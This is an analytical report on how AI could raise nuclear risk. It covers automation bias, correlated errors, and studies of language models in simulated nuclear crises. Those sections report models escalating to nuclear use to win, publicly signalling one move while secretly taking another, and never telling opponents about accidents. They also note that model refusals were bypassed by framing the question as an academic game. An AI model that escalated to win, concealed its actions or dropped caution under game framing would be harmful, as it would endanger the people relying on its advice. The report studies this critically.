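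| When the first alarm is false, how often the second system also gives an alarm | Chance that an attack is real after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (fully independent) | 99% |
| 1 time in 100 | 91% |
| 1 time in 10 | 50% |
| Every time | 9% |

So two systems can disagree about nine out of ten false alarms and still leave a leader with even odds that an alarm is real. The leader could not tell this from the screens, which look the same in all four rows.

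Merging satellite and radar data is only one way AI can create such links between sources. Two agencies may use separate programs trained on the same images, and both programs may misread an unusual camouflage net that those images didn't include. An analyst may also ask a chatbot to check a report that the same chatbot wrote. In 1979, one false input reached the screens of several headquarters at once, and anyone who counted screens instead of sensors would have seen strong confirmation.

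Models bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

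In Feng's article, the Chinese AI specialist Tian Feng recommends the traditional remedy of checking information against multiple sources. That works only if someone traces each source to its origin. For example, many outlets in several countries carried the story of the Chinese ship within days, but they all relied on CNN, so reading ten articles gave a reader no more evidence than reading one. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), which summarizes an opinion piece on the subject, was right to describe the episode two weeks later as "as-yet independently unverified".

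### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. It leads people to overlook problems when the machine doesn't flag them, and to follow the machine's recommendations even when other information shows they are wrong.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task that involved watching several gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right but sometimes failed to point out an event. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without an aid. Students with the aid also often followed its wrong recommendations, although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always correct.

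Professionals make these mistakes too. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), airline pilots in a flight simulator missed about 55 percent of the automation failures. Every pilot who received a false engine fire warning shut down the engine, even though the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Many later remembered seeing additional signs that the simulator had never displayed. Similar false memories could mislead any investigation that relies on asking officers what convinced them.

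In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew the most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make them more likely to trust AI too much than no course would. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes, while an officer on warning duty has trained for years and is thinking about a war.

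Evidence from real operations suggests that training can make the bias worse. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. In the British case, the software had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question that classification. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

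A machine can mislead people who trust it by leaving out information as well as by giving a wrong answer. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the crew falsely believed two systems were working: the data link that shares aircraft positions and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. The data link had been down for about three hours that evening. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship fired at two jets within about a minute, hitting the first and narrowly missing the second. A legal officer elsewhere in the group gave the first clear warning from outside the ship, after noticing friendly markings on what others were treating as a cruise missile.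 The accounts of the investigation do not blame AI, but they show how quickly a crew can act on incomplete information about a battle.

### Slovic and Lin's argument

These cases all involve false or missing information. Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Lin, who works on technology and security, argue that AI could contribute to nuclear war even if all the information leaders got from it were accurate. Their argument doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent or have bad intentions.

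They think the main human weakness AI could amplify is psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep up with the number of victims. A leader can understand that a million people would die, yet feel nowhere near a million times the concern they would feel for one person. Leaders can also focus on a vivid, immediate goal, such as saving their own troops, and give too little weight to later famine and social collapse.

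In a survey, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war against Iran, in which a nuclear strike on a major city would end the fighting sooner and prevent any further American troop deaths. In one version the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and in the other 2 million. Support was 31.6 percent in the first version and 27.6 percent in the second, although the second strike would kill twenty times as many people.

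Participants then saw both strikes side by side, one causing 2 million deaths and the other 100,000. Support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, as the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

The first result is weaker evidence of numbing than it looks. Someone who would never bomb a city with nuclear weapons rejects both versions, so most participants had no reason to change their answers with the death toll. The fall to 5.1 percent is also easy to explain, because anyone willing to use a nuclear weapon would naturally choose the one that kills fewer people. The rise to 40 percent is harder to dismiss, because some people who had rejected the nuclear strike they first saw accepted one after the options changed, though nobody had given them false information.

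This result matters for software that proposes options, because even if a program listed two nuclear strikes with accurate casualty estimates, the larger one would make the smaller one easier to choose. People can write such lists too, and Slovic and Lin also object to a Pentagon review aimed at giving the president more nuclear options. AI would make it easier to produce many options quickly, and the software would determine their order and which ones appeared together.

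In one hypothetical exercise, AI correctly detects a rival's mobile missile launchers moving. A worried official, uncertain what this means, interprets it as possible preparation. The danger comes from that interpretation, and more detections would give the official more to interpret. The proposed remedy is institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their own worst impulses, even when AI increases the pressure to act.

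The weakest part of the argument is its connection to AI. The survey tested people who had no AI, no advisers and no responsibility for the outcome. It shows that a menu of options can change a person's choice, but not that AI would write worse menus than generals do. A program could be designed to describe individual victims, show the long-term effects of each strike, or always list waiting as an option. Slovic and Lin are right that accuracy isn't enough, but whether AI makes the problem better or worse depends on what its designers build it to show.

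### Can AI catch human errors?

The best answer to these worries is that people also make terrible mistakes, and machines could catch some of them. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might, but the ship's combat system had correctly recorded that it was climbing. If the crew had trusted the computer more than their own frightened impression, the passengers might have lived.

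Software that challenges people could help in other cases too. A program could have warned the crew of the Gettysburg that data from friendly aircraft had been missing for hours. Albergotti's sources think AI would probably have recognized the school in Minab. A well-designed assistant could have shown that none of the original sources for the report on the Chinese ship mentioned nuclear components.

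Using AI to question human conclusions is safer than using it to raise alarms, because its errors do less harm. A mistaken objection takes someone a few minutes to check, while a false report of an attack could start a war. The advantage shrinks when leaders have only a few minutes to decide, and an enemy might delay the response to a real attack by tricking the software into raising doubts. Neither problem was serious in the case of the ship, which would still be at sea the next morning.

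People and machines catch each other's errors only if they don't rely on each other too much. Suppose a program makes 100 mistakes a year, and officers who know it is unreliable catch 90 of them, so ten get through. A better version makes only 20 mistakes, but the officers have come to trust it and catch just eight, so twelve get through. These numbers are invented, and if the officers had stayed more vigilant, far fewer mistakes would get through with the better program than with the old one. Accuracy figures for the software alone can't show which happens, but armed forces could find out by planting known errors and counting how many their officers catch.

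## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have put language models into invented crises and recorded how often they choose force. Nobody can test an AI adviser on whether to threaten a nuclear strike by planting known errors and counting how many go undetected, because there is no fact to check the advice against, as there is when an officer checks whether a truck really was a missile launcher.

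### The first experiments

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2024. In each simulation, one of five models of the time, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, ran all eight "nation agents", according to a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute HAI. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis at all. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated at first in every scenario, and that all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons.

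The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts by giving both the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. There were 214 experts, according to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an unsigned skyresearch blog post. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and varied strongly with changes to the scenario.

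Those models are long obsolete. The studies from 2026 tested newer ones and asked more directly about nuclear weapons.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known study is *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026 by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. He ran a tournament in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 warheads to Beta's 347, but Beta had the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

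On each turn, a model assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent, then forecasts the opponent's next move. It then publicly announces a move, which Payne calls the signal, and privately chooses its real action, which may be different. Both sides act at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

The models choose from 30 actions that range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They are given a description of each action in words, but not the number Payne assigned to it. Concessions are below zero, the first use of a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon is 450, and full strategic nuclear war is 1,000. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game. Actions at the nuclear level also carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which raises the action by one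 to three steps. Only the side that had the accident is told that it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels. Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats in the tournament, because a model playing against itself fills two.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
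| Threat of a strategic strike or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row represents three cases of full strategic war, only one of which a model chose. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through the accident rule. In one game it chose a final warning, which an accident raised by one step. In the other it chose a campaign of several tactical strikes, which an accident raised by three steps.

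Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but no model did, and opponents took them for deliberate aggression. Inadvertent escalation would work the same way between real states that had stopped talking to each other.

The models also never chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. Payne finds this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

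The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. A side that gives ground while its opponent attacks loses territory, and territory decides who wins. A leader who accepted a small loss to save a million people would get no credit for it. The scenarios also discourage backing down, with warnings that allies will defect or rivals will take advantage if the leader does so.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side retreat. Opponents reduced their own level of force after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, and after 18 percent of actions at the tactical level or above.

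### The effect of deadlines

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in only one of its six seats in the open-ended games, and lost all four of those it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it reached that level in all eight of its games and won six. In one game, a race for mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then used one and won.

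Claude escalated about equally in open-ended games and games with deadlines. Against other models, it won all six open-ended games but only two of the six with deadlines, partly because it had come to predict that GPT-5.2 would show restraint.

Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another. This is a sensible warning for buyers of such systems, but the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference. The games with deadlines also had different stories, some of which strongly encouraged nuclear use. In one, the leader was told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another referred to the nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons, but also included the words "all options must be considered".

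Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, but argues that GPT-5.2's behavior was too consistent across scenarios for the stories to explain it. The race for mining rights supports his argument, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there even though the scenario's text doesn't mention them. Still, Payne says that 21 games are too few to support firm statistical conclusions.

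### What the 95 percent figure measures

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and many other outlets repeated the number. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), makes a milder claim in its headline but later quotes Payne on 95 percent "tactical nuclear use".

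Both versions appear in the paper. In its results section, the 95 percent figure is for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signaling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and actual use was less common. In a later section on the nuclear taboo, the same figure is for tactical use.

The two statements can both be true. In a tournament of 21 games, 95 percent means 20 games. The first statement covers games in which both sides signaled, while the second covers games in which at least one side crossed the tactical threshold. Across the 42 seats, two per game, the models signaled in 41 and crossed the tactical threshold in 32, so use was less common than signaling.

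The figure for nuclear use includes every action numbered 450 or higher, but two of those actions are threats to destroy cities, which don't involve firing a weapon. A model that went straight to such a threat would count as having used a tactical weapon. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state made a strategic threat when nobody had crossed the nuclear threshold, so the true number of games with nuclear use may be slightly below 20.

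The figure also describes whole games, not single decisions. According to an appendix, 28 of roughly 600 actions, or about one in 20, were at the tactical level or above and came before a game's last turn. The two players together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each player crossed the threshold at random on one turn in 20, at least one would do so in about 80 percent of games. The figure for whole games isn't misleading, because a single use in a real crisis would be catastrophic, but it can't be compared with results from studies that ask a model for a single decision.

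### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published the largest of those studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI. They asked eight American and Chinese models for advice in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half the scenarios concern escalation in a crisis. The rest cover arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons, and how to respond when another state tries to acquire them.

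Each scenario has blanks for real country names, and some versions add a sentence that raises the pressure, such as a warning that the state's survival is at risk. These variations produced 9,514 prompts. Every model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, a model had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The share of responses that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Random choice would produce a nuclear option 40 percent of the time. Nearly all of the models' nuclear recommendations were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 percent of its responses, and Claude never did.

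The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this for 42 percent. An official who wanted support for a nuclear threat might get it by asking again.

Averaged over all models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. The difference could still mislead an American planner who used a model both to advise the United States and to predict what North Korea would do. The sentences about survival and nuclear strikes had less effect than the choice of country. They significantly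 raised the share of nuclear answers for three models, by at most eight percentage points.

A single score for how "hawkish" a model is would hide differences between types of decision. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it advised against cooperating on arms control 69 percent of the time. In the scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons, nearly every answer advised against doing so.

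The fixed list of options limits what the benchmark can show. A real adviser could suggest a private message to the enemy, a call to an ally or a request for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation cases, usually proposing a combination of the listed options or attaching conditions to one. In arms control cases, they chose it 14 times out of 24, always proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Some of the models' apparent opposition to arms control may therefore be due to the benchmark offering only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" as choices.

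### The same question in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last decision in a ten-round contest between two fictional countries over a resource called "oranium", varying only the language. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none. A launch eliminates Beta, which cannot retaliate, and wins the game at once. The model is told that Alpha's leaders expect to win, with no mention of civilians or ethics.

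Alpha is losing badly in one scenario, tied in another and far ahead in the third, where it will win without a launch. Each model faced every scenario 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the launch rates in English and Japanese for five of the nine models.

| Model | Losing (English / Japanese) | Tied (English / Japanese) | Winning (English / Japanese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
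| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

The other four models mostly behaved like GPT-5.2 and launched in the great majority of cases in any language. Japanese reduced launches only in models that sometimes did not launch in English. Other languages had no consistent effect. For example, French cut Claude Sonnet's launches to zero in the winning scenario but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 to 100 percent.

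A second test separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet received the winning scenario in English and was told to reason in English, it launched 93 percent of the time. When it received the same English text but was told to reason in Japanese, it launched 37 percent of the time. Claude had translated the non-English prompts and might have softened them, but this test used no translated prompts, so softening cannot explain the drop.

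When the models reasoned in Japanese, they often wrote about moral cost and millions of lives, though the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once among 8,646 written explanations. Moral language was associated with restraint in English too. In the winning scenario, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where its reasoning contained moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons say much more about the victims, and that models learn this emphasis in training. This is plausible but unproven, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

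The study's most worrying result may be that an instruction with no strategic content more than doubled Claude Sonnet's launch rate. Sonnet launched in 40 percent of the winning cases in the main experiment and 93 percent after Touchent told it to reason in English, which it presumably would have done anyway.

### How much depends on the rules

All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results across them can show how much a test's design affects the outcome.

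| Test | GPT-5.2's role and goal | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Leader who wins by gaining territory | 17% of seats |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a last turn | 100% of seats |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country, with no score to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser told to win, with no retaliation possible | 100% of answers |

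The rows use different units, and Payne's include some threats, but differences in counting can't explain the gap between 2 percent and 100 percent. The tests differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference matters most, though the reward is the obvious candidate. GPT-5.2 launched every time when its instructions were to win and launching carried no penalty, and almost never when it had no game to win. The model has no single rate of nuclear use that holds across situations, so neither figure measures its general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

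Some critics think Payne's wording also encouraged the result. In nick238's discussion thread *Shall we play a game?*, a commenter quoted a line from the instructions in Payne's published code: nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". The line presents nuclear weapons as a normal instrument of policy, although it also calls for careful consideration and does not order a launch.

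In the paper, Payne answers a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that models need some recognizable background to reason about a nuclear crisis, and that each model behaved in its own way whichever side it played. He adds that the three models had the same prompts but behaved very differently, so the prompts cannot have dictated the outcome.

This is a good answer to the objection that the prompts fully determined what the models did, but a weaker one to the objection that the prompts made every model more aggressive. All three models received the same encouragement, so comparing them with each other cannot reveal its effect. To measure that effect, Payne would have to run the same games with neutral wording, or with points for lives saved, and see whether the models still used nuclear weapons.

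### Fictional stakes and missing people

Many people who would never harm anyone use nuclear weapons in computer games, where nobody dies, and a language model may treat a simulated crisis in much the same way. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which describes a simulation of military targeting decisions, warns that more abstract simulations may involve less moral judgment. This concern applies to simulations that use a resource as abstract as "Oranium".

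Touchent chose the board-game setting partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. The refusals suggest that the models would be more cautious with a question that looked real, but also that this caution is easy to remove, since calling the exercise an academic game was enough. Military planners run exercises regularly, and a model that treats a plan as a game might help write one that officers later use in a real operation.

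A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison between models and humans on the same nuclear decision. Payne writes that the models show little sign of the nuclear taboo, but he had no people play the same games. Lamparth and colleagues did include people, but their crisis had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out.

History is a weak comparison for the models' behavior. No leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but none since then has been in a crisis where the rules rewarded nuclear use and nothing else could prevent defeat. People in such a game might use nuclear weapons too. Almost a third of the Americans in Slovic and Lin's survey supported a nuclear strike to end a war sooner. Payne suggests that the taboo may be more fragile than it looks, because history contains only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

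Jensen and colleagues deliberately left out a human comparison. They say experts disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need answers from a wide range of people, and they recommend collecting those answers. Until somebody does, these studies can show that one model is more aggressive than another, but not that models are more aggressive than the people they would advise.

### What the games are evidence about

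The main expert objection comes from Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, who directs a security research lab at Berkeley. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames exist to study human judgment under pressure, so a game between language models provides data about those models but very little about how a nuclear war between people would unfold.

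Panda and Reddie are also unsurprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models can learn from it.

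Payne agrees that the study is mainly about "machine psychology". He hopes such games could help test theories of war, but only after researchers have established where models reason like people and where they don't. Panda and Reddie's caution about that use seems right. Their objection is much less reassuring about AI advisers, because there the models' own behavior is what matters. If their explanation is correct, there is reason to expect the same slant in a model that drafts options for a general.

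The studies are also limited by the age of the models they tested. Payne expected newer versions to replace his soon, and they have. Jensen and colleagues say their results hold only for the versions they tested. Newer models may be more or less restrained, and the studies can't show a trend because each used different rules as well as different models. The method seems more likely to last. It involves asking many times, varying the wording and the country, and including scenarios with and without deadlines.

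### Playing a leader and advising one

In Payne's games, the models had the final decision, which no government proposes to give them. Payne (2026) accepts in *Shall we play a game?*, his essay about the study, that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT. He told Axios that the models matter because they are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". American forces used Claude during the Iran war, though mostly to help officers work with other software.

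A model that recommends a nuclear threat in one answer out of five will not cause one crisis in five to become nuclear, because leaders can ignore its advice. Most presidents would reject the idea, and some would stop trusting the software. But even rejected advice could do harm, because a nuclear threat on a list of options could make a large conventional strike look moderate, the same contrast effect as in Slovic and Lin's survey.

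An AI adviser could also push a leader toward restraint. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the open-ended games that its opponents took advantage of it. An adviser like that might calm an angry leader, or it might encourage an enemy to keep pushing. Payne counts GPT-5.2's defeats as a strategic failure. But when it played against itself in an open-ended game, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, which most people would call a success.

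None of these studies measured whether a model's advice changes a person's decisions. Jensen and colleagues list that as future work. A test would be fairly simple to set up. Officers would face the same simulated crisis with advice from a model, from a human adviser or from no one, and researchers would compare the orders they gave.

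## Threats to retaliatory forces and the automation of retaliation

Even if no leader takes advice from AI, it could also make nuclear war more likely if a state comes to believe that AI lets an enemy find and destroy its weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Nikita Lalwani calls second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. While both sides have it, striking first is suicidal, so neither side has to hurry in a crisis. But a side that expects to lose this capability has a reason to launch its weapons before they can be destroyed.

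According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker trying to take away a major nuclear power's ability to retaliate would simultaneously have to prevent a launch on warning, track every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes, and destroy the mobile launchers that Russia and China can scatter in a crisis. Finding the weapons is the hardest part, and AI might help with that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and of AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher.

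### How AI might find hidden weapons

A mobile launcher, a large truck that carries a missile, is visible in ordinary satellite photographs only in daylight and clear weather. Radar satellites can produce images through clouds, but a truck is harder to recognize in them. Intercepted radio signals may reveal that a missile unit is active without giving its exact position. Software that merges all three could use an intercept to choose where to point the satellites next, then follow the roads the truck could have taken. Analysts can do this for a few launchers but would struggle to do it for a hundred at once.

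Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour and a satellite sees it once an hour. By the next pass, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometers. With a pass every ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometers. But the launcher could also drive 20 kilometers during an attacking missile's 30-minute flight, which gives a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometers, far too large for one warhead. Better image recognition alone would not shrink this circle. Knowing the roads would narrow the search, and a missile fired from nearby or able to change its aim in flight would help more.

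Submarine hunters rely mainly on sound. In July 2026, American helicopters near Hawaii dropped floating microphones called sonobuoys, which fed sound to a Lockheed Martin program that helped the crews identify targets. As Peck (2026) explains in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, operators on the ground could label an unfamiliar noise, retrain the program and send the update back to the helicopter. Lockheed says this takes less than five minutes and that a crew can now monitor eight sonobuoys at once, up from four. Lockheed's figures concern recognizing a submarine already within range of the microphones, not finding one in the open ocean.

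China is working on the larger search for submarines. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a planned network of sensors across the western Pacific, in five layers from the seabed to space. Singer takes this project seriously, though he dismisses the fear that governments will let machines launch nuclear weapons. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, goes further and writes that the submarine "will no longer move unseen".

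### The technical case for doubt

Sanchez (2026) reaches a different conclusion from Stupples in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, the most detailed recent assessment. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, could improve detection, and only incrementally. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics, "for now", keeps the seas far from transparent.

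A submarine's disturbance of the earth's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect it only a little more than twice as far away. Sound travels much farther, but *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming seas are shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

American missile submarines can also hide in tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean, and Stefanick (2025) expects that hunting them would cost a huge amount with a highly uncertain result. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor can hear a submarine 10 kilometers away. It covers about 314 square kilometers, so an attacker would need roughly 95,000 sensors to watch 30 million square kilometers. If AI doubled the range, each sensor would cover four times the area, and the attacker would still need about 24,000. The attacker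 would also need a ship, aircraft or missile close enough to attack every submarine it found. A small fleet is easier to threaten because one lucky detection could matter a great deal. Britain, for example, usually keeps only one missile submarine on patrol.

Even excellent tracking would probably leave survivors. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. This assumes that each launcher's fate is independent of the others', which may not hold. A noisy pump in every submarine of one class could expose them all, while a good decoy could save a whole brigade of launchers. Defenders can also use tunnels, move at irregular times, jam sensors or behave unusually in peacetime so that an enemy's software learns the wrong patterns.

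In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI give a reason to be less confident about the coming decades. As an illustration rather than a forecast, they suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 there would have been a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the last of twelve planned American submarines had made its first deployment. Faster research would also help make submarines quieter, and an attacker would still have to build and lay the sensors. But a navy can update its software in minutes, while it has to use a submarine's hull for decades. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar point about strategic weapons in general, which take so long to modify that their owners might not keep up with an enemy's discoveries.

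### Why belief can be enough

A state that fears losing its second-strike capability may become more dangerous even if that capability is intact. RAND, an American research organization, held workshops where experts imagined the nuclear balance of 2040, and the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* summarizes the results. Many of the AI specialists doubted that AI would work well enough by then to play a significant role in nuclear decisions. The nuclear strategists answered that it didn't have to work perfectly, because an adversary only had to think it did. Edward Geist, one of the RAND researchers, said people who expected to lose if they hesitated could develop "itchier trigger fingers". SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also treats perceptions as a separate way for AI to affect deterrence.

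A government that fears losing its retaliatory force can loosen its launch rules, for example by adopting launch on warning or letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. It can also plan to use nuclear weapons earlier in a conventional war, or build more of them. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and expects a tenth to survive a first strike, leaving 20 for retaliation. If better surveillance cuts the surviving share to 3 percent, only six will be left, and the state will need about 670 warheads to have 20 survivors again. Its rival sees an arsenal more than three times as large and can't be sure that the extra warheads are meant only to preserve the state's ability to retaliate.

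Computers can feed such fears, as they did in the Soviet Union. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selective data that mostly confirmed their existing beliefs about American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Historians disagree about how dangerous that scare was, but the program made the fear worse without any change in what American weapons could do.

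An attacker needs to be nearly sure of finding every submarine, because a single survivor could destroy many of the attacker's cities, but a defender may start to worry if there is a 10 percent chance that its submarines are visible. A technology too unreliable for an attacker to act on may therefore still lead a worried defender to loosen its launch rules. Sanchez's findings make a disarming strike look unlikely, but they do not remove the danger that governments will prepare for one.

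Some evidence suggests that the attacker may be tempted too. In wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics, many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The players knew it was a game, but even a much smaller percentage would alarm most governments.

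### Conventional strikes that look nuclear

A state may misread the aim of an attack on its nuclear forces because many military sites and systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An air base may house both kinds of bomber. A satellite that watches for intercontinental missiles may also warn troops about short-range ones, and one radio network may carry orders to both nuclear and conventional units. If an enemy destroyed such a satellite to win a conventional battle, the defender would see its warning system fail, as it might in the first minutes of a nuclear attack.

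*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems, and even nuclear weapons, especially quickly. If ten sites fail within minutes, the defender has little time to work out what the attacker intends. Targeting software could create the same problem if it ranked a radar highly for its conventional value and nobody had recorded that nuclear forces also depend on it. Planners could put such sites on a "no strike" list only if they could identify them, and states usually keep that information secret.

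Under its published nuclear doctrine, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Ukraine nevertheless struck a Russian early-warning radar in 2024, and in June 2025 it attacked strategic bombers with drones it had smuggled close to their bases. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia could not easily mistake these attacks for the start of a nuclear strike. The same drones would look much more threatening coming from a nuclear-armed rival.

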